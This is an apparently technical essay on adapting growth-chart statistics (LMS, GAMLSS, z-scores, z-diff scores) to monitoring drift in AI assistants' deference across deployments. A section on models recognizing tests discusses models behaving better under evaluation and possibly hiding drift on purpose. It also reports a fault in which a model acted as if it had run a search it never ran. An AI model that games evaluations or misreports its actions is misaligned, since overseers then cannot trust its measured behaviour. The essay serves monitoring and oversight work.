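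When false alarms are very rare, missed cases distort ratios between rates less than differences. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used a judge that missed many state-aligned answers but seldom flagged other answers by mistake. Every reported rate was therefore too low by roughly the same factor, which cancels when one rate is divided by another. The paper reports odds ratios, where the factor nearly cancels only if the rates are low.

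All of this assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on what it is judging. Fiedler tested this by having judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, q₁ + q₀ − 1 was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, hardly better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could therefore lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. The same problem could arise with a single system if drift changes its answers in ways that affect the judge's error rates. For example, judges tend to favor long answers, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that stronger judges reduce this bias but do not eliminate it. An assistant that becomes wordier as it becomes more deferential might therefore keep its old score.

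A judge also can't detect a change that affects only the defects it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. With such a judge, a defect rate near zero isn't reassuring, and it could stay near zero while the defects the judge misses got worse.

### When the judge changes

Scores from before and after a change of judge can't be compared directly, because q₁ and q₀ no longer cancel. Suppose the company switches to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A deployment whose true rate is still 20% will score 34 instead of 22. Among deployments averaging 10 turns, that is a jump of two standard deviations, and it occurs across the whole population in the same month.

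Updating a judge model can change the scores it gives to the same material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set, but the difference was not clear on the wider pool. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a separate justification for each.

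The remedy depends on how the scores have changed. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the company can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the judge now ranks the answers differently, no conversion will work, and the company has to score the old answers again. A change in ranking matters especially for centiles, because they are ranks. Even the fairly orderly Qwen upgrade replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, though some would have changed even if the same version had scored them twice. If the scores have bunched together, as Mistral's did, the company should not adopt the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 judgments to identify which case applies. The company can rescore only if it has kept every reply, which is easier with answers to test questions than with customers' private conversations.

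A judge that the company reaches through an API may also change without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly score a set of anchors, which are fixed answers that people have already scored. Drift in the monitored system can't affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores indicates that the judge has changed. In a test with a real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. It needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks, because applying an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A company can avoid silent changes by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, but that judge will become outdated.

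### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell tests from real use, which is a further weakness of fixed questions that no judge can correct. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest release did best.

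A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one. If a model did, and always behaved 5 points better on tests than with users, the difference would cancel in a before-and-after comparison, much as a judge's constant bias does. Improvement in test recognition between releases is more worrying, because an upgraded model that is better at recognizing the questions might look less deferential on the chart while treating its users the same as before, or worse.

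Kaplan looked for signs of this. Two AI judges scored the questions at about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but the model drifted no less on the self-interest stems that looked most like tests than on the others. The model mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of the questions, in a condition that produced no drift. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental drift, but the experiments did not include a model that hides its drift on purpose.

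Questions taken from real use are harder to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A company could save a fixed set of several hundred such openings and replay them to every deployment each month, which would keep the questions constant and give the model few cues that it is being tested.

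Replaying has its own errors. One GPT-5.4 fault was "calculator hacking," in which the model does sums in its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. Replaying predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the test environment differed from the live one. Replaying old conversation openings also can't show how users have adapted to a system that has changed.

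### Which covariates to adjust for

A covariate should be something that legitimately changes how a healthy system behaves and that the system's own drift cannot change.

Language is usually suitable to adjust for. A deployment that gains Swahili-speaking customers should not look abnormal just because the measure gives lower readings in Swahili, as the Assistant Axis did. Task difficulty is also suitable if somebody rates it before the assistant answers. If the company calls a task hard whenever the assistant gets it wrong, a deteriorating assistant will appear to be facing increasingly hard tasks, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the decline.

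The reasoning setting is also a suitable covariate, because the operator chooses it. In Kaplan's tests, before any retraining, Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 96% of the time with reasoning on and 83% with it off, so the two settings need separate curves. The company also needs to test the model in both settings and chart both results, even if it currently uses only one. When 75% of the retraining data was harmful, the model would still have been well within the reasoning-on curves, so testing only with reasoning on would have missed the drift.

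Calendar time fails as a covariate because adjusting for it hides drift that all the deployments share. Suppose a series of silent updates makes all 400 deployments one point more deferential every month. If the month is a covariate, the median curve will rise by a point a month, and every deployment will keep its centile. After a year, the median at 10 turns will be 32, a score that was two standard deviations above the median when the chart was new. If the company has good reason to expect a change in September, when younger pupils start using the homework helpers, it should adjust for the pupils' ages instead. Adjusting for the month would also remove any drift that happened to begin in September.

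Conversation length is the hardest covariate to judge, because whether to adjust for it depends on how the company measures it. Suppose a homework helper's conversations average 10 turns and its deference score is 20, the median. Over a year, the helper becomes more willing to give way, so pupils who used to drop a wrong claim after a firm correction now keep arguing. By the end of the year, the average conversation lasts 40 turns and the score is 32.

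As before, 32 is the median at 40 turns but has a z-score of +2 at 10 turns. Adjusting for the current length of the helper's conversations therefore keeps it in the middle of the chart and hides the whole movement. Statisticians call this adjusting for a mediator, because the adjustment is for conversation length, which the deference itself increased.

The feedback in this example is invented, but something like it may occur. *Who's in Charge?* found that most groups of conversations with a marked potential for distorting reality escalated as users sought agreement, received it and built on it. The study did not test whether agreement made the conversations longer.

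Leaving out length would create the opposite error. If the pupils had been given longer assignments, the score of a helper that hadn't drifted would also have risen from 20 to 32, and the z-score of 0 would be correct. The live averages are identical in the two cases, so the company uses a scripted test to tell them apart. A simulated pupil insists on a false claim at turn 10 of one conversation and at turn 40 of another, and the company compares each result with the curve for that turn. The script sets the length of each conversation, so drift can't change it. The score at turn 10 will have risen if the helper has become more deferential, but will still be about 20 if only the assignments have changed.

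A company that has only live traffic can compare each deployment with the curve for its average conversation length in its first few months, and chart length separately. This will wrongly flag some deployments whose users have taken up longer tasks, but a reviewer can read the conversations and clear those deployments. The mix of topics needs the same caution, because an assistant that agrees with everything may attract people looking for agreement.

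## Fitting the centile curves and checking them

Once the company has a score and a conversation length for each deployment in its reference population, it has to turn 400 points into curves. Makers of growth charts assume that the distribution of measurements changes smoothly with age. If the company assumes the same of scores and conversation length, deployments that average 18 or 22 turns help to place the curves at 20. If it instead sorted the deployments by length into ten groups of 40 and counted off the centiles within each group, fewer than one deployment per group would lie above the 97.7th centile on average, so the outer curve would jump from one group to the next.

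### The LMS method

The most widely used technique is the LMS method. Cole (2020), in *Sample size and sample composition for constructing growth reference centiles*, explains it and applies it to measurements of 6,878 Dutch boys. At each age, three numbers describe the distribution. The median is μ. The coefficient of variation, σ, is the standard deviation divided by the median. The power ν describes skewness: at ν = 1 the distribution is a symmetrical bell curve, and at lower values it has a longer upper tail. (LMS stands for lambda, mu and sigma, lambda being an older symbol for ν.)

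The software fits each of the three numbers as a smooth curve. It chooses the curves that make the observed measurements most probable, but subtracts a penalty for bending. Without the penalty, the curves would follow individual children's measurements. In the Dutch data, the median curves used 12 to 16 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of flexibility on which a straight line counts as 2. The skewness curves used at most 4.5.

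A score y then has the z-score

z = ((y/μ)^ν − 1) / (νσ),

or z = ln(y/μ)/σ if ν is 0.

Suppose the company switches to a harder set of questions, on which a few healthy deployments score far above the rest. At 20 turns, the fitted curves give μ = 40, σ = 0.25 and ν = 0.5, and one deployment has a deference score of 62, which is 1.55 times the median. The square root of 1.55 is 1.245, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.245. Dividing by νσ = 0.125 gives z = 1.96, the 97.5th centile. A formula that ignored skewness would divide the 22-point excess by a standard deviation of 0.25 × 40 = 10 and get 2.2, the 98.6th centile. If all 400 deployments averaged 20 turns, the company would expect ten healthy ones to score above 62 after adjusting for skewness, but only five or six without the adjustment.

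To draw the chart, the company runs the formula backwards. The score at a chosen centile is

y = μ(1 + νσz)^(1/ν),

or y = μe^(σz) if ν is 0. At 20 turns, z = +1.96 gives 62 and z = −1.96 gives 22.8. The upper curve is 22 points above the median and the lower one only 17 below it. Repeating the calculation at every length produces the full curves.

The median curve is easier to fit if the horizontal scale is stretched where the measure changes fastest. Babies grow faster than older children, so Cole fitted the curve for height against the square root of age. Conversation length probably needs a similar adjustment, since an extra turn is likely to matter more after two turns than after a hundred.

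### GAMLSS, and when to model the tails

The LMS method belongs to a larger family with the cumbersome name of generalized additive models for location, scale and shape, or GAMLSS. The user chooses a distribution with up to four parameters, and each parameter has its own equation:

g(parameter) = fixed effects + random effects + smooth curves.

Here g is a link function, such as the logarithm, which prevents a standard deviation from being negative. Fixed effects adjust for variables such as a child's sex or whether a model's reasoning is switched on. Random effects account for differences between groups of measurements, such as those from different studies. Because the spread has its own equation, it can grow with conversation length at a different rate from the median.

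The fourth parameter usually describes kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are compared with those of a bell curve. Adding it improved the fit for all four measures in the Dutch data, though only marginally for height. But the seven inner curves, from the 2nd to the 98th centile, hardly changed, and the visible differences were at the 0.4th and 99.6th. Cole therefore advises against modeling it on a chart that stops at the 3rd and 97th centiles, even if kurtosis is present. A company that wants to flag only one healthy deployment in a thousand does need to model kurtosis, but will have very little data to estimate it from.

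The best distribution depends on the measure. *Whole-body CT attenuation and volume charts from routine clinical scans* (Wachinger, Renger and colleagues, 2026) presents charts for 106 organs and other structures, built from more than 350,000 scans. It uses a generalized gamma distribution for volumes, which allows only positive values. For attenuation, which is how strongly tissue blocks X-rays, it uses a distribution that allows for both skewness and heavy tails.

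### Rates, counts and scores at the limit

The LMS formula suits measures like height, which are always positive and have no fixed maximum, but many AI measures are percentages capped at 100%. If the median deference score rose to 70% while σ and ν stayed at 0.25 and 0.5, the formula would put the 97.7th centile at 109%. GAMLSS can avoid this because it can in principle use any distribution, including discrete, mixed and truncated ones, as *Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) points out. The following distributions would suit the measures discussed so far.

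| Measure | Example | Suitable distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed number of prompts | The assistant gives way on 36 of 180 | Beta-binomial |
| Number of events in live traffic | Severe cases in a month's conversations | Negative binomial, adjusted for the number of conversations |
| Score that is often exactly 0% or 100% | Aligned replies from a well-behaved model | A mixture of the exact limits and a beta distribution for the rest |
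| Average of many graded answers | Mean rating from a judge | Box-Cox or another skewed distribution |

A binomial distribution accounts only for sampling variation. An assistant with a true rate of 20% gives way on 36 of 180 independent prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Healthy deployments also differ in their true rates, and the beta-binomial distribution accounts for both kinds of variation. If the total standard deviation is 6 points, as in the original example, sampling variation makes up a quarter of the variance. With only 50 prompts per deployment, the total standard deviation would rise to about 7.7 points. A chart based on 180 prompts would flag too many deployments that answered only 50, unless the model took the number of prompts into account.

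Averaging repeated tests causes the same problem. *Design and other methodological considerations* warns that charts based on the average of two or three measurements have curves too close together for clinics that measure once. Suppose the company averages three runs per deployment when it builds the chart, but afterwards does only one run per deployment each month. The z = +2 curve will be at 31 instead of 32, and about 14 of 400 healthy deployments will exceed it each month instead of nine.

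Rare events produce ties between deployments. If every deployment had 1,000 conversations a month and a severe case in 0.076% of them, the rate found on Claude.ai, about 47% of deployments would have no cases in a given month. All of these would, by definition, be at the 47th centile. One case would put a deployment at the 82nd centile, and two would put it at the 96th. No choice of distribution can remove these jumps. The company could combine several months of traffic, but it would then notice changes later.

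A ceiling has similar effects. If 55% of healthy deployments give the aligned answer on all 180 prompts, the median and every curve above it run along the top edge of the chart. One misaligned reply would move a deployment from the 100th centile to the 45th. A mixture distribution describes this correctly, but harder prompts would make the chart more useful.

### Methods that assume less

A company that doesn't want to choose a distribution can take the outer curves directly from the data. Wellek (2025), in *An investigation into the statistical precision attainable with a distribution-free method*, tests a procedure that Wellek helped to devise in 1995:

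1. Fit a curve for the average score at each conversation length.
2. Fit a straight line to the sizes of the deviations from that curve, ignoring their signs. The line shows how the spread changes with length.
3. Divide each deviation by the height of the line at that length, and put the results in order.
4. For a band that holds 90% of deployments, find the scaled deviations that cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Multiply them by the line and add the average curve to get the two limits.

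With 400 deployments, about 20 fall outside the band on each side. The procedure doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but it does assume that the shape is the same at every conversation length. If scores were symmetrical in short conversations and skewed in long ones, the band could hold 90% of all deployments and still be wrong for both the shortest and the longest conversations.

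Quantile regression makes neither assumption. It fits a separate curve for each centile, so the upper and lower curves can have different shapes. Wellek counts this as a serious disadvantage, although it would be an advantage if the shape really changed with length. Quantile regression also needs more data. Wellek's target was a 90% chance, at every age, that between 3% and 7% of healthy individuals would lie beyond a limit meant to cut off 5%. In one test with symmetrical data, the distribution-free method needed 2,350 individuals to reach this target for a single limit. Quantile regression needed about 2,900, even with a simpler age trend. For both limits, the distribution-free method needed 3,330 individuals, about eight times as many as the company has deployments.

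Warped Bayesian regression takes the opposite approach and transforms the data until they follow a bell curve. Rutherford, Fraza and colleagues (2022), in *Charting brain growth and aging at high spatial precision*, used it to chart 188 brain regions in 58,836 people. A mathematical function (the warp) stretches or compresses the measurements to remove skewness and heavy tails, and an ordinary regression then does the rest. The z-score is

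z = (y − ŷ) / √(s² + u²),

where y is the warped measurement, ŷ the prediction, s the standard deviation among healthy people and u the model's uncertainty about its own prediction. The LMS formula has no counterpart to u. Suppose a deployment is 12 points above the prediction and s is 6. Where data are plentiful, u is near zero and z is 2. At a rare conversation length, where u might be 4.5, z falls to 1.6. This prevents a poorly estimated curve from producing a stream of extreme scores, but it also means that a real fault is harder to detect in an unusual deployment.

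A GAMLSS model with a beta-binomial distribution seems the best starting point for the company's chart, because the number of prompts is known and 400 deployments are too few to fit the curves without assuming a distribution. The distribution-free band is still a useful comparison, because a large gap between the two sets of curves would suggest that the chosen distribution is wrong.

### How brain charts combine different scanners

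A centimeter is the same in every clinic, but two MRI scanners can give different readings for the same brain. This is a batch effect, a difference caused by the measuring conditions and not by the person measured. Bethlehem and colleagues had to deal with it on a large scale. They collected 123,984 scans of 101,457 people from more than 100 studies, covering ages from before birth to 100, and fitted the curves to the healthy people among them. For the volume of gray matter, the main equation was, in outline,

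log(μ) = constant + sex + software version + age terms + study effect.

Software version refers to which of the program's five variants measured the scans. Because the equation gives the logarithm of volume, a study effect of 0.03 means the study's readings are about 3% above the common curve. A second equation, for the spread, has its own study effect because some scanners produce noisier readings than others.

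The model treats the study effects as random effects that follow a bell curve centered on zero. It pulls the estimate for a small study toward zero, because a large difference in a few scans may be mostly chance. In the CT charts, the typical study effect for organ volumes was only about 2.8% above or below the common curve. It was larger for some measures that depend on the timing of the contrast dye or on the patient's state, such as those of the bladder and blood vessels.

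Rutherford and colleagues adjusted for each of their 82 sites instead of each study, because a study that uses several scanners has several batch effects. An adjustment can also remove real differences. If a study happened to recruit people with unusually thick cortices, adjusting for the study would remove that difference along with the scanner's effect. For the same reason, the company should not adjust for each customer separately. If all of one customer's deployments were too deferential, the adjustment would make them look normal.

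A hospital with a new scanner doesn't have to rebuild the chart. It scans some healthy local people and estimates how far their readings are from the existing curves. If a is the average difference and b the ratio of the local spread to the chart's, a patient's z-score for a bell-shaped measure becomes

z = (y − μ − a) / (bs),

where s is the chart's standard deviation. Bethlehem and colleagues found that more than 100 scans gave stable, unbiased results. Alyas and colleagues got reliable results with 30 or more, though "reliable" is a generous word for what they measured. They calibrated a chart repeatedly with different samples of local controls, and each time compared epilepsy patients with those controls. With ten controls, fewer than 30% of the results fell within the range found by a much larger study. With 30 controls, half of them did.

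The controls must come from the same scanner as the patients. When Alyas and colleagues used 30 controls from a different scanner, the pattern of differences across brain regions was unrelated to the correct one (a correlation of −0.09). Using controls of the wrong age did far less harm. Calibrating with controls over 40 for patients under 40 still gave a correlation of 0.84 with the results from age-matched controls, because the chart already accounted for age.

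### What plays the scanner's part for AI

The judge is the closest counterpart to a scanner, because it produces the reading without affecting the deployment. The program that sends the test questions and any model that plays the user can also affect the reading without affecting the deployment. A server is different from a scanner because it runs the model, so a new server or a new version of its software can change the answers that users receive. If customers' conversations run on the same equipment as the test, a lasting change in the answers is drift, whatever the technical cause, and adjusting for the server would hide it. The company should adjust for a server only if the difference is confined to the test.

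Suppose the company runs its tests on rented servers that customers never use. A change of server could shift every reading by up to about 3 points, as in Kaplan's tests. The company can measure the shift by testing the same deployments on the old and new servers, which is much easier than sending patients to two hospitals. If each test has a random error of 3 points, testing 30 deployments on both servers gives the average difference with a standard error of 0.8 points, and testing all 400 would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points.

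The old and new conditions have to overlap. If the company changes its judge on the day the provider updates the model, and keeps no old answers for the new judge to score, no formula can separate the effect of the new judge from the effect of the update. The same problem arises within the reference data if one judge scores all the short conversations and another scores all the long ones, because a difference between the judges would then look like an effect of length.

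Using a single adjustment also assumes that the batch effect is the same across the chart. Alyas and colleagues make this assumption for scanners, where one scanner might read a little low at every age. The assumption is riskier for judges, since a judge that favors long answers may affect a wordy homework helper's scores differently from a terse banking assistant's. The company can check by estimating the adjustment separately for short and long conversations, and for terse and wordy deployments.

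### How many deployments a chart needs

For a bell-shaped measure at a single age, Cole gives the sample size needed to place a centile with a chosen precision:

n = (1 + z²/2) / SE²,

where SE is the standard error in z-units. The 1 represents uncertainty about the average, and z²/2 represents uncertainty about the standard deviation, which matters more the further a curve is from the median. The formula is the same for height, weight or deference, because the units cancel. It assumes that the n deployments are independent.

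If all 400 deployments averaged 10 turns, the standard error of the median would be √(1/400) = 0.05, or 0.3 points on the original deference scale. At z = ±2 the standard error would be √(3/400) = 0.087, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 3/0.05² = 1,200 deployments. With 400, the curve labeled as the 97.7th centile could be anywhere from about the 96.6th to the 98.5th, so the company would know only to expect between 6 and 14 healthy deployments above it in a typical month.

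Conversations in real deployments vary in length, so there are fewer at each length, but smoothing makes up for part of the loss. In an older calculation, which treated each age separately, 1,000 eight-year-olds were needed to estimate the 97th centile for height with a standard error of 0.053. Cole's simulations achieved the same precision with 452, because data from younger and older children also helped to estimate the curve. He puts the gain at a factor of 2.3. The factor for an AI chart could be higher or lower, depending on how much its curves bend.

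For charts from birth to age 20, Cole recommends between 7,000 and 25,000 children of each sex. With 7,200 well-chosen children, the curve meant to mark the 2.3rd centile has a 95% chance of falling between the 1.7th and 3.1st. With 26,000, the range narrows to the 1.9th to 2.6th. Extending his formula to 400 children, well below the sizes he simulated, gives a standard error of about 0.3 at z = ±2, which would make the outer curves little more than guesses. A chart of deference against conversation length has no equivalent of infancy or puberty, so it should need fewer units than a growth chart, but 400 is still a small number for estimating anything beyond the middle curves.

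The company can also choose how to spread its data collection across lengths. Cole found that the median curve needs many extra infants, since it is steepest in infancy, but that the outer curves need a more even spread of ages. He recommends basing the design on the 2nd and 98th centiles, so a study of 10,000 children would include 1,039 in their first year and 380 aged 19. The company can't plan live traffic this way, but it can use the scripted test to collect more data at the lengths where the curves are least certain.

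More data won't help if it comes from unhealthy deployments. Suppose 20 of the 400 deployments have a fault that raises their average score from 20 to 38. The median of the whole group rises by less than half a point, but the score that cuts off the top 2.3% rises from 32 to about 39. Wachinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in their CT data from hospital patients, where removing abnormal organs changed the 5th and 95th centile curves for attenuation more than the median. To identify those organs, they had five language models read the radiologists' reports and list the abnormal organs, quoting the sentence that supported each finding. In a second round, the models reconsidered the findings they had disagreed on. The model chosen for the final filter found 92% of the abnormalities that people had marked. A company could filter its deployments in a similar way, using incident reports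 and reviewers' notes.

### Checking the fit

The simplest check is to plot the curves over the raw scores. *Design and other methodological considerations* calls this essential, because nobody can judge the fit from the curves alone. The company should also convert every score in the reference population to a z-score. If the model is right, these z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every conversation length, and the corresponding centiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

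A worm plot shows how a model fits badly. Stef van Buuren and a colleague developed it for growth charts, and Cole recommends it for testing the fit across the age range. To make one, the company divides the deployments into, say, four groups by conversation length and sorts the z-scores within each group. At each rank, it subtracts the z-score expected from a perfect bell curve from the actual one and plots the difference. The points form a wiggly line, the worm, which should be flat and close to zero.

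| Shape of the worm | Error in the fitted curves |
|---|---|
| Flat but above zero | The median is too low |
| Rising from left to right | The spread is too small |
| U-shaped | The model allows for too little upper tail, or too much lower tail |
| Low at the left end and high at the right, flat in between | Both tails are too light |

Even if the model is perfect, chance can move the middle of the worm up to about 0.25 z-units from zero in a group of 100 deployments. A median that was wrong by 1.5 points on the original deference scale could therefore go unnoticed.

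A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its data, so the company also sets aside some deployments that it doesn't use in the fitting. It counts how many of these lie beyond each curve, separately for short, medium and long conversations. Suppose 1% of short-conversation deployments and 9% of long-conversation ones lie above the 95th centile curve. If the two groups are the same size, 5% of their deployments lie above it overall, so a single combined count would miss both errors. The check needs a lot of data, because anywhere from one to ten of 100 healthy deployments could lie above a correct 95th centile curve. Also counting those above the 75th centile curve gives a more sensitive test of the spread, but is less informative about the tails.

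The data the company holds out determine what it can test. Rutherford and colleagues fitted their model to half the people from each site and tested it on the other half. This could not show how well the model would work on an unfamiliar scanner, so they added 546 people from six new sites. INTERGROWTH refitted its curves with one site left out at a time to see whether any site was very different from the rest. The company could do the same with each customer or industry. It should never split a deployment's months between the fitting and the test, because the test would then include deployments that the model had already fitted.

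Refitting on different samples shows how much the curves depend on the particular deployments in the reference population. *Charting confidence in white matter brain charts* (Kim, Rudravaram and colleagues, 2026) refitted 504 GAMLSS charts, based on 35,120 people, 100 times each, leaving out a random 5% of the people each time. For most people, the average change in z-score was no more than 0.06. A formula that takes the model's assumptions as given gave less than 0.003, so a company should not rely on the software's standard errors.

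Even the larger figure understates the uncertainty, because two samples that each contain 95% of the same people are nearly identical. For a simple average, leaving out 5% produces only about a quarter of the variation that a completely new sample would. The ordinary bootstrap, which Cole used, is better. The company draws 400 deployments at random from its 400, allowing repeats, and refits the curves. It does this several hundred times, and the variation among the results approximates the true uncertainty.

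Kim and colleagues also built a neural-network version of their charts, which was much less stable. The average change in z-score was up to 0.14 for most people, and the standard deviation of the changes was 0.45, compared with 0.15 for GAMLSS. The comparison was not quite even, because the networks trained on less data and the team varied them by switching off parts of the network instead of retraining. Still, it suggests that a simple model works better for a small reference population. A stable model can still be inaccurate, however. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved trend would hardly change from sample to sample, but it would always miss the curve.

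### At the edge of the chart and beyond

Curves are least certain at the ends of the covariate range, because there is data on only one side. In the refits by Kim and colleagues, the GAMLSS median curves varied most near the ends, but by at most 1.6%. The neural network curves varied by up to 10% at the youngest ages.

The problem is worse if few units are near the edge. In one of Wellek's simulations, placing one limit took 2,110 people when their ages were spread evenly across the range, 6,910 when they were concentrated in the middle, and 1,160 when they were concentrated at the ends. A company's deployments are likely to be concentrated in the middle, with only a handful averaging as few as two turns or as many as a hundred.

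Cole recommends including two or three times as many people as usual in the youngest and oldest groups, or collecting data beyond the chart's age range and then trimming the curves to fit. The World Health Organization measured children up to age six for a chart that ends at five. The company could run its scripted test up to 60 turns and publish curves only up to 50.

Beyond the last data point, the curves depend entirely on the formula. In the original example, the median was 20 at 10 turns and 32 at 40. A straight line and a logarithmic curve that both pass through these medians differ by at most about 2 points between 10 and 40 turns, and data from 400 deployments might not show which is right. At 100 turns, the line gives a median of 56 and the logarithmic curve gives 40. If the standard deviation is still 8, a deployment that scores 56 has a z-score of 0 on one chart and +2 on the other.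 The checks described above can't show which median is right at 100 turns, because they all use data from inside the range.

Some formulas go wrong faster than others beyond the range of the data. Bethlehem and colleagues used fractional polynomials, which are sums of powers of age and can include its cube. In a chart that uses turns instead of age, a cubed term grows eightfold between 40 and 80 turns. The team warns that extending a chart to the whole lifespan from only part of the age range can bias it, which is one reason they gathered scans from before birth to age 100.

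Measurements can also fail near the ends of the range. Rutherford and colleagues advise caution with their charts for children aged two to seven, because the software that measured the scans was not adapted to brains that young. A judge that is accurate on 20-turn conversations may also miss things in 200-turn ones, and the curves would then reflect the judge's errors as well as the assistant's behavior.

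The company will probably meet this problem often, because a new model or tool can make conversations longer than any in the reference population. It should not give a centile for a deployment outside the range of the reference data. Until it has tested enough healthy deployments at the new length, it can compare the deployment with a fixed limit or run the scripted test at a length the chart covers.

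## Detecting slow change in one system

In the earlier example, a deployment's deference score rises from 17 to 26 in nine months, which moves it from the 31st centile to the 84th. The centile curves can't show whether that rise is unusual, because the company fitted them to one score per deployment.

A centile chart based on the spread of scores in each month doesn't show how much a healthy deployment's centile normally changes over time. Suppose healthy deployments at one company keep nearly the same centile all year, while those at another vary so much that this month's score is a poor guide to next month's. If the spread of scores in any single month is the same at both companies, the same curves fit both. Yet a rise from the 31st centile to the 84th would be alarming at the first company and routine at the second. Growth charts have the same limitation. In *Growth references*, van Buuren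 (2007) warns that a chart of attained height or weight contains no information about how children change centiles as they age, although such charts are widely used to follow individual children.

### How often healthy individuals cross centiles

Only repeated measurements of the same individuals can show how much a centile normally changes. *Weight centile crossing in infancy* (Cole, Singhal and colleagues, 2016) analyzed the weights of about 1,350 infants in Cambridge, England, most of them weighed every month for a year. In the first month of life, the change in z-score had a standard deviation of 0.6, and a change of that size would move a baby from the 50th centile to the 73rd. From about five months, the standard deviation was only 0.2. These small changes can add up. *Evaluating national guidelines for monitoring early growth using routinely collected data* reports that 41% of children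 in Bergen, Norway, crossed at least one channel of the weight chart (the gap between neighboring centile lines) between the ages of six weeks and one year.

Cole and colleagues report that the correlation between one month's z-score and the next rises from about 0.8 after birth to more than 0.97 at the end of the first year. This rise explains why centile crossing becomes rarer. If z-scores have a standard deviation of 1 on both dates and a correlation of r between them, the change has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). That is 0.63 when r is 0.8 and 0.24 when r is 0.97, close to the spreads measured in Cambridge.

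Cole had earlier used such correlations to draw thrive lines, which cut across the ordinary centile curves on a weight chart. A nurse weighs a baby twice, four weeks apart, and joins the two points. If the join is less steep than the nearest thrive line, the baby is among the slowest 5% to gain weight, given where it started. A baby with a first z-score of z₁ has an expected second z-score of r × z₁, which is a little nearer the median, and the slowest 5% fall below

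r × z₁ − 1.645√(1 − r²).

With r = 0.9, roughly the correlation between weights at four and eight weeks, a baby who starts at +1 can fall to 0.18 before crossing the limit, a drop of 0.82, while one who starts at −1 can fall only to −1.62, a drop of 0.62. The heavier baby can fall further because part of a high reading is usually temporary. From about seven months, the thrive lines slope downward, so a baby can lose a little weight over four weeks without counting as failing to thrive.

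Nobody has scanned enough people repeatedly to draw thrive lines for the whole human lifespan. Researchers have sometimes inferred change from the slope of the median curve instead. Di Biase, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Mapping human brain charts cross-sectionally and longitudinally*. They fitted centile curves to the first scans of about 2,800 British adults aged 47 to 80, then compared the slope of each median curve with the change between the same people's first and second scans.

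The curves understated the true rate of change for all four brain measures. The largest gap was 26% for gray matter volume and 44% for cortical thickness. In a second group, of American children aged 9 to 11, the gap reached 99%. Differences between generations can distort a curve fitted to a single round of scans, but Di Biase and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gaps, because the children were all nearly the same age.

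Individuals were even harder to predict. According to the chart, all four measures should decline in older adults, but each measure rose in 21% to 42% of people. Some of those rises must be scanner noise. Using the chart to predict a person's second scan gave an error only 2% to 18% lower than assuming no change.

The same problem affects the deference curve, which rises by 12 points between 10 and 40 turns. The rise comes from comparing deployments that have short conversations with different deployments that have long ones. A single deployment whose conversations lengthen from 10 turns to 40 might rise by 5 points or by 20. An AI company can measure this more easily than a hospital can, by running the scripted test on the same deployments at both lengths.

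### The z-diff score

*Using normative models pre-trained on cross-sectional data* (Rehak Buckova, Fraza and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing chart with data from a small group of healthy people measured twice. Its z-diff score divides a person's change by the change expected in healthy people.

Suppose a deployment scores y₁ on the first date and y₂ on the second, and the chart predicts ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for its conversation lengths on those dates. The predictions may differ, so the unexplained change is (y₂ − y₁) − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁). A healthy deployment's score departs from the prediction by an amount with standard deviation s on each date, and the two departures have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their difference is

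s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ).

The correlation reduces the variance because whatever is permanently unusual about a deployment cancels when the company subtracts one date from the other. The score is therefore

z-diff = ((y₂ − y₁) − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)) / √(2s²(1 − ρ) + v²),

where v is the chart's uncertainty about the predicted change. With a large reference population and little change in conversation length, v is close to zero. Dividing everything by s then gives a simpler form:

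z-diff = (z₂ − z₁) / √(2(1 − ρ)).

Suppose a deployment's z-score moves from 0.2 to 1.6, and healthy deployments have a correlation of 0.8 between the two dates. At 10 turns, that is a rise from about 21 points to 30, or from the 58th centile to the 95th. Dividing the change of 1.4 by √0.4 = 0.63 gives a z-diff score of 2.2. Only about 1.4% of healthy deployments would rise this much. Both readings are within ±1.96, so a company that looked at each month separately would have flagged nothing. The rise from 17 to 26 has a z-diff score of 2.4 at the same correlation.

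The ±1.96 limits are for a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between two z-scores has that standard deviation only when their correlation is 0.5. In this example the difference is 1.4, so the company would miss the change if it used those limits.

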